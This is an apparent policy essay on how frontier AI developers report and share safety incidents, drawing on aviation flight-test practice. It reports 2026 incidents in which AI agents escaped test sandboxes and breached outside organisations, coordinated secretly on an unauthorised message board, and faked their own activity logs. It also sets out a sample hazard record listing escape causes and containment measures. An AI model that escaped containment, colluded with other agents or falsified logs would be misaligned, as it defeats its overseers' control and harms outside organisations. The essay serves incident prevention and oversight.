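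Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, rely mostly on press reports, so they seldom include events that developers have kept quiet. In 2024, MITRE, which holds the airlines' pooled data, opened a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents.

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). ISACs already pass warnings about cyberattacks among companies in many industries. The plan focused mainly on threats to critical infrastructure rather than developers' own accidents. A year later Meserole argued that, because people already trust the existing centres and channels, policymakers should build on them instead of setting up new ones.

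The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, adds little to what companies tell one another about their failures. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might find an incident that the company had overlooked, but those terms don't include telling competitors about it.

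### Reports to governments

Three laws require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, although New York's had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
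| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Do rivals see the report? | No, the state receives it confidentially | Not routinely | Not routinely |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

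Developers and members of the public can report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. From 2027, the state must publish an annual summary of the incidents with the companies' names removed. These summaries could help rivals, but a lesson might be a year old by the time it reaches them.

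The law's first large test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks in many steps.) KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that month that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. A state official confirmed this at a hearing on 10 August, saying that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, developers must report only a limited set of events, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and only if they happen outside an evaluation.

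A lower threshold would have required OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, but other developers, such as Anthropic and Google, would still have had no right to read the report. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a 15-day limit would have given it until 4 August to report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out, the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the industry.

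GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends that reporting rules also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. It also wants regulators to try "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage companies to report early and candidly. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, the Frontier Model Forum argued in its brief that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. It warned that companies will limit what they share if joining an exchange can trigger a duty to report.

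The Forum has a point, since the FAA had to have NASA collect pilots' reports for much the same reason. But the Forum assumes that companies share near misses voluntarily, and it has published no evidence that they do. An exchange can also coexist with compulsory reports if the law specifies that sharing information with competitors creates no new duty. The two proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to, though GovAI's would let someone outside the industry check whether companies were reporting.

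### Who knew, and when

Some of the 2026 events occurred during security evaluations, in which a developer measures how well its models can attack computer systems, and others during more ordinary web tasks. Where the exact date isn't clear, the table gives the latest date by which the developer must have known about the event.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When rivals could have learned from public sources |
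|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it |
| A Google model reaches an outside system | May | By September | September, when Google confirmed a press report |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June | By September | Probably September at the earliest |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; late July from OpenAI; 26 August in detail |
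| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | By 10 October | By 10 October |
| A Meta model reaches an outside system | By August | By August | August |

Anthropic's first breach became public three to four months after it happened, and Google's three to five months after. OpenAI identified its part in the Hugging Face attack only a week after the attack ended, but Hugging Face had already told the public four days earlier that somebody had broken in. The detailed reports came six weeks after the attack.

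OpenAI might have found the problem sooner. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Its staff may not have understood then what the agents were doing, but by flight testers' standards the activity may have been a near miss. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

The organisations whose systems the agents entered or probed also often had to wait to find out. The Australian government heard about the June breach in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. The Canadian government learned from outside researchers about apparent attempts to hack its national library and archives. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments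 in AI safety* (2026), Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported these attempts on 28 September, four months after the first one. Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although they resembled earlier activity that it had confidently attributed to the company. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

These delays have different causes. A developer may not notice an event, or it may notice but keep quiet while it investigates or because its lawyers advise it to. A sharing agreement can help only when the developer has noticed the event, and the public record rarely shows whether it had.

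### What an early warning might have changed

What the companies told one another in private is unknown, so the effect of an earlier warning can only be inferred. All four developers had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and one of them may have sent the others a confidential message. As of 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* listed nothing with a title about the summer's incidents. The Forum had published a paper on security practices for AI agents on 3 June, between the first breaches and the Hugging Face attack.

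If Anthropic had noticed its first breach by the end of April and sent the other members a short warning that a model under test had reached real systems, OpenAI would have received it ten weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could then have checked whether its own tests were properly sealed off, and might have taken the irregular activity in May more seriously. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious, and a warning that a model had broken into three organisations would have made it obvious.

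But Anthropic may not have known about its breaches in April. It disclosed them ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's own agents, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old records. If so, open disclosure was already working as a form of sharing in July. The main failure in April would then have been that nobody at Anthropic noticed the breaches, and better monitoring would have helped more than a better agreement.

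A warning might also have led OpenAI to look for the wrong problem. Anthropic described its evaluations as misconfigured, so its lesson was to check how a test is set up. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a software flaw, which a team could have missed even after checking its settings. A useful warning would have needed to describe the general danger as well as the particular mistake.

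If Google understood in May what its model had done, it had at least five weeks to warn OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Google's and Meta's cases both involved Irregular, an outside firm that tests the security of AI models. Such a firm could pass on a lesson faster than a committee, because it can correct the same weakness in every client's tests without telling the clients where it first appeared. It could also repeat one mistake across several companies. Its contracts determine whether it may use one client's failure to protect another, so a developer that wants such warnings would do well to allow them explicitly.

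### What the public reports teach

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. On the same day, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Mission Local, METR also reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

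Another developer can learn from this to test whether its agents can communicate with one another, even if it believes they can't reach the outside world. It should also keep a record of the agents' actions where they can't alter it, because the agents' own logs may be false.

Details are easily lost in retelling. Mission Local wrote that the agents were essentially trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A developer that accepted Mission Local's account might hide the answers more carefully and assume the problem was solved, but agents looking for the scoring method would still have a reason to break out.

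The investigators' terms limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The reports on Hugging Face explain far more about the agents than about the people who were supposed to be monitoring them. The G650 investigators, by contrast, could examine Gulfstream's management as well as its aircraft.

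Anthropic's disclosures also contain some lessons. After describing its evaluations as misconfigured, it announced on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A rival can learn from this where Anthropic thought the danger lay. Its later report on the Philadelphia tip is less useful to others. The model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it filled in a form on a police website about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, so no officer received it. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but a competitor would need to know which change worked.

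### Plans made since the summer

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body would be modelled on the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, people familiar with the plan hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

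SAFA could fill part of the gap, because its planned tasks include rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. According to 李's Chinese summary of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, SAFA would also support outside testing before a model's release and accredit independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or who could join. They did not expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments.

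Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and prefers to make each company responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Other critics worry that SAFA's founders could write standards that keep out competitors, especially developers who release their models openly. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern.

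The newest agreement that includes developers is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the French presidency published on 9 November. The Dutch government posted the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Canada, France, the Netherlands, Bahrain, Finland and Norway signed it along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed.

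The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control over AI systems. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and they plan a public collection of non-sensitive evaluation results (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). That goes further towards shared warnings than the White House accord, but studying a mechanism doesn't give engineers someone to call when a test goes wrong. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth.

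On 10 November, Australia's government announced plans for a law that would make frontier developers notify it rapidly of incidents, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The same day, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare breach. One was to explore protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm notes, however, that the plan for compulsory reports doesn't yet limit how the authorities could use what a company tells them.

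## Which features would carry over to AI developers, and which would not?

The most direct attempt to copy aviation began on 4 August 2026, when a group of technology companies published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others wrote the first version. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems three weeks before the draft was published.

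SAFE would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. It has no results yet, and in September its backers were still asking for comments on the draft. Flight testers have decades of practice, so it makes sense to compare SAFE and its competitors with what worked for them.

### Who would run it?

The Flight Test Safety Committee is cheap to run, and no manufacturer controls it. Volunteers from rival AI developers could probably organise a yearly workshop in the same way. They would need a venue, a programme and permission from a few employers.

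Handling reports of current incidents takes much more work. The flight testers' committee answered the NTSB 22 months late, and the shared database decayed while nobody had lasting responsibility for it. SAFE's draft sets much shorter deadlines, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July. If the four days had run from then, SAFE would have had a report by 24 July, about a month before OpenAI's technical report.

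Volunteers with full-time jobs could hardly promise to analyse such reports in time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated professional organisation, perhaps modelled on the centres that share warnings about cyberattacks, and mentions membership fees as one way to pay for it.

Companies also have to trust whoever runs the reporting system. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes flying into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He reported it to NASA because NASA could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the outcome. He objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because the participating organisations would run it and governments would only observe.

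The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub, inspired partly by NASA's system. A government host would resolve Accascina's objection, but it has drawbacks. The flight test database, for example, closed because its old software could not meet federal security rules. Accascina doesn't want the industry to wait for governments. He would have public institutions help define incidents and spread the lessons, which seems easier to arrange than a new agency.

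### A hazard record for an AI test

AI developers could adopt the flight testers' hazard analysis almost unchanged. The record below is an invented example in which a developer measures how well an AI agent can break into practice servers, and lets the agent read a few websites for technical documentation.

| Field | Entry | Could the company release it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Agent attacks practice servers and may read a short list of websites | Yes, without the model's name |
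| Hazard | Agent enters a computer system outside the test | Yes |
| Cause 1 | The network filter allows more addresses than the team intended | Yes |
| Cause 2 | A practice server has the same name as a real one | Yes |
| Cause 3 | Agent exploits a flaw in the filter software | To the supplier at once; to everyone after the repair |
| Cause 4 | Agent takes a real system for part of the exercise | In general terms; the full transcript only to trusted testers |
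| Effect | Theft or damage at an outside organisation; unreliable test results | Yes |
| Measures that lower the probability | Block every unlisted address; try to reach a forbidden address before the run; give practice servers names that can't exist on the public internet | Yes |
| Measures that lower the severity | Keep real passwords out of the test; limit the number of agents | Yes |
| Stop condition | Any attempt to reach an unlisted address stops all agents; anyone on the team may also stop the run | The rule, but not how the monitoring software works |
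| Corrective action | Cut the connection, save logs where agents can't alter them, cancel passwords, warn anyone affected | Yes |
| Risk level | High, because the model found unknown software flaws in earlier tests | The level, but not the evidence |

Sharing most of the record would do a developer little harm. For example, knowing that testers should try to reach a forbidden address before they start wouldn't help a competitor win customers, and it would tell an attacker little. Such checks might have exposed Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.

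Cause 3 is more sensitive, because other companies may use the same filter and an attacker could exploit the flaw. Security researchers already handle such flaws by telling the supplier privately and publishing after the repair. That routine doesn't fit cause 4. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model misuses access it should never have had, there is no patch to issue. So it isn't obvious when the transcript would become safe to publish. The company could instead release a test that shows whether other models make the same mistake. SAFE's draft proposes a catalogue of such tests.

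The evidence for the risk level is the hardest thing to share. An aircraft maker can describe a stall without revealing how far its new jet will fly or how much fuel it will burn. But a model's ability to find software flaws is both the hazard and something customers pay for, so a full account would show rivals how good the next product is. The same problem applies to the agents that escaped in July, roughly 95 per cent of which ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may also limit joint tests of unreleased models.

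AI developers also lack a common filing system. Flight testers can look up a hazard by the certification rule that requires the test, but AI developers mostly choose their own tests, so they would first have to agree on categories. SAFE's draft makes a start by listing reportable events, such as an agent that exploits an outside system without authorisation, or one that continues to probe a live target after its operator becomes suspicious. Under the draft, a company would have to report that an agent entered a real system even if the agent mistook the system for a simulation, as in cause 4.

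### Will the lesson hold for the next model?

The same aerodynamics apply to every manufacturer's wings, so a good report on stalls can stay useful for decades. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the new model may get past a filter that stopped the old one. Krell adds that agents' behaviour varies between runs, so even the same model may not repeat a failure when testers try to reproduce it.

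Many lessons apply to several companies at once. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) states that outside researchers often report a flaw to only one developer when it affects others too, and recommends a central organisation to pass such reports on. It is harder to predict how long a lesson will stay useful. In the illustrative record, causes 1 and 2 concern the network and would threaten a test of almost any capable agent. The measures will become outdated sooner than the causes. For example, limiting the number of agents may be enough for one model but useless for another that can start copies of itself elsewhere.

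Flight testers have a milder version of this problem, as the G650's stall near the ground showed. They treat an old record as a list of questions for the new aircraft. AI developers could do the same if they noted in each record when somebody last tried the measures and how capable the model was. An old rating of "low" without that information could do harm, because a busy team might rely on it.

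A far more capable model may also fail in ways that nobody has listed. A hazard list written before July 2026 might well have omitted the agents' secret message board. Taylor Oxford's team brainstorms hazards before opening any database, and this practice would therefore matter more in AI testing than in flight testing.

### Closed meetings and competition law

The Frontier Model Forum could give senior AI testers regular private talks with people who run the same tests at rival companies, as the Manufacturers Flight Test Council does for senior flight testers. The usual objection is competition law. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that its members had been careful even in discussing how to detect the copying of their models, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, argues that companies'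 lawyers can't approve direct contact between engineers because the law is too unclear. Its authors contributed to a bill that would clarify the law, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

Most legal commentary suggests that incident reports are fairly safe to exchange legally. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considers them unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but accepts that legal uncertainty alone may stop companies from sharing them. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September 2026, offered to meet any developer with a concern.

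Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between AI developers. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one and cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation between rivals (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

The legal risk increases when rivals discuss slowing down. On 18 September, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit gives company lawyers a reason to worry about any meeting between these firms, even though the case isn't about incident reports. Engineers comparing failed tests would be wise to meet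 separately from executives discussing release dates.

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said the request for a waiver sounded like "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate a slowdown need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The European carmakers' cartel on exhaust cleaning shows that such fears can be justified. But if these experts thought current law could handle even a coordinated slowdown, it should also be able to handle an exchange of hazard records.

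There is a precedent for guidance from the two federal antitrust agencies, which announced in 2014 that competition law should not block the legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Such guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, however, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit antitrust exemption for this kind of sharing.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July, would do much the same for AI. It covers risks that arise during testing as well as after release, including a model that evades its developer's control, so it would fit an escape from a test better than the Forum's agreement does. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce such risks. Any company receiving information would need internal controls to limit other uses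 of it. The bill doesn't permit companies to exchange prices or costs.

The bill deals only with competition law. SAFE has no safe harbour, and its draft asks members to preserve instructions, logs and passwords as evidence. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that anyone who sues the company could demand those records.

| What a company may fear | Protection offered or proposed | What remains |
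|---|---|---|
| An antitrust case brought by the government | Agencies can review a plan in advance; new guidance under discussion | Reviews often take months |
| An antitrust suit by customers or rivals | The Schiff–Banks bill | The company must prove its purpose |
| A damages suit after an incident | None in SAFE or the bill | Claimants may obtain the evidence |
| A penalty based on its own report | GovAI recommends trying safe harbours; Australia has agreed to explore protections | Neither is in force |
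| Loss of trade secrets | Contracts, such as the Forum's agreement | A rival can't forget what it has learned |

A closed exchange may harm outsiders even if it is legal. ProMarket makes this criticism of Project Glasswing, in which 40 large companies share technical data and have access to a powerful model that others can't use. Members can strengthen their defences before their competitors can. Small aircraft makers outside the manufacturers' council have a similar disadvantage. The simplest remedy is to publish whatever can be published, as the council did with its radio calls.

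### Removing the company's name

De-identification works best when many organizations could have submitted the record. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so a member that receives an anonymous record knows it came from one of five others, and details such as the number of agents may rule out four of them. The victim may also disclose the incident publicly, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI had traced the attack to itself.

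Competition law also complicates the sharing of anonymous information. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy institute, asks the agencies to presume that an exchange is lawful if the information is routine, old enough, and combined from several companies without naming them. As a first step, it wants them to restore a 1996 rule for health care price and wage surveys, which required data more than three months old from at least five contributors.

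A hazard record contains no prices, so it doesn't need to meet the standard for sharing price data. A cautious lawyer who applied that standard anyway would remove most of the record's value. Companies would have to wait three months before sharing an incident, so Anthropic's first breach in April could not have been shared until July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. They would also have to combine data from at least five companies, and an account of one company's escape can't be averaged with four others.

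At flight test workshops, speakers give their names and the audience promises not to use what they say against them. AI developers could do the same in a closed meeting and publish only the general lesson. Accascina suggests a similar division for SAFE, with individual reports kept confidential and lessons made public by default. The developer could correct errors and point out dangers, but would not decide alone what to publish.

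Sharing lessons publicly matters more in AI than in aviation. Few people can build a jet, but anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and run it as an agent. A small team that never hears about an earlier accident could repeat it and harm organisations that have no connection with the team.

### Testers who aren't on board

Test pilots listen to competitors partly because the next accident could kill them. AI testers don't face that danger, and the 2026 failures harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face. AI testers may therefore be less interested in a rival's near miss, and have less standing to object when a manager wants to continue a test.

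Organisations can have reasons other than fear of death to share safety lessons. Nuclear operators cooperate because they believe that one accident could ruin them all, and AI developers now have some reason to think the same way. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal led Australia to plan rules for every frontier developer. But a shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep one another's failures quiet, so the organisations that bear the damage should take part in the exchange. Hugging Face's work on SAFE is a first step towards this.

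AI testers already have some of the personal ties that lead flight testers to talk to each other. Researchers often move between rival companies, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. But they seem to lack a professional society specifically for people who test frontier models, with its own training, prizes and ethical standards. If they had one, a tester's standing would depend partly on colleagues outside the company. Such a society can't be created quickly, since the test pilots' society was almost forty years old when its safety committee began. A yearly workshop on failed tests would be an inexpensive first step.

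A society could also agree on who may stop a test. A pilot who dislikes what the aircraft is doing can break off the manoeuvre, but an AI tester may need a manager's permission to shut down an expensive run. That is why, in the illustrative record, anyone on the team may stop the test.

### Failures that nobody else can see

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article, raised a more basic difficulty. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go astray without a report, but the public learned of the AI failures only when companies chose to disclose them. His example was ROME, an agent built by Alibaba. A firewall detected its escape, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem. Flores said the escape then appeared as an anecdote in a long technical paper, and the media did not report it for months. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies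 the immunity that persuades pilots to report. Accascina conceded the point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

This objection is hard to answer, because voluntary exchange collects only what a company has noticed and is willing to share. In aviation, the NTSB's investigations fill part of the gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the EU's incident rules by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. It adds that when the same body plays several roles, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them.

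Earlier proposals would have missed many of the 2026 events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported a reporting system and cited NASA's as an example of confidential reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued for compulsory reports, drawing on nuclear power and aviation. Both concentrated on models already in use, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine safety-critical industries and treated near misses as a separate design question. By November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) was using coverage of near misses as a criterion for comparing countries.

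Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They could notice a failure before the company had decided whether to report it. But unlike the NTSB, which doesn't need a company's consent, they would be there by invitation, and a company could limit what they examined, as OpenAI did with METR.

AI developers also have no authority like the FAA to certify their frontier models. When the manufacturers' council learns something about engine failures, it can ask the FAA to change the test every new aircraft must pass. An AI developer could read the illustrative record, skip the check on forbidden addresses to save a few hours, and release its model without anyone outside the company finding out.
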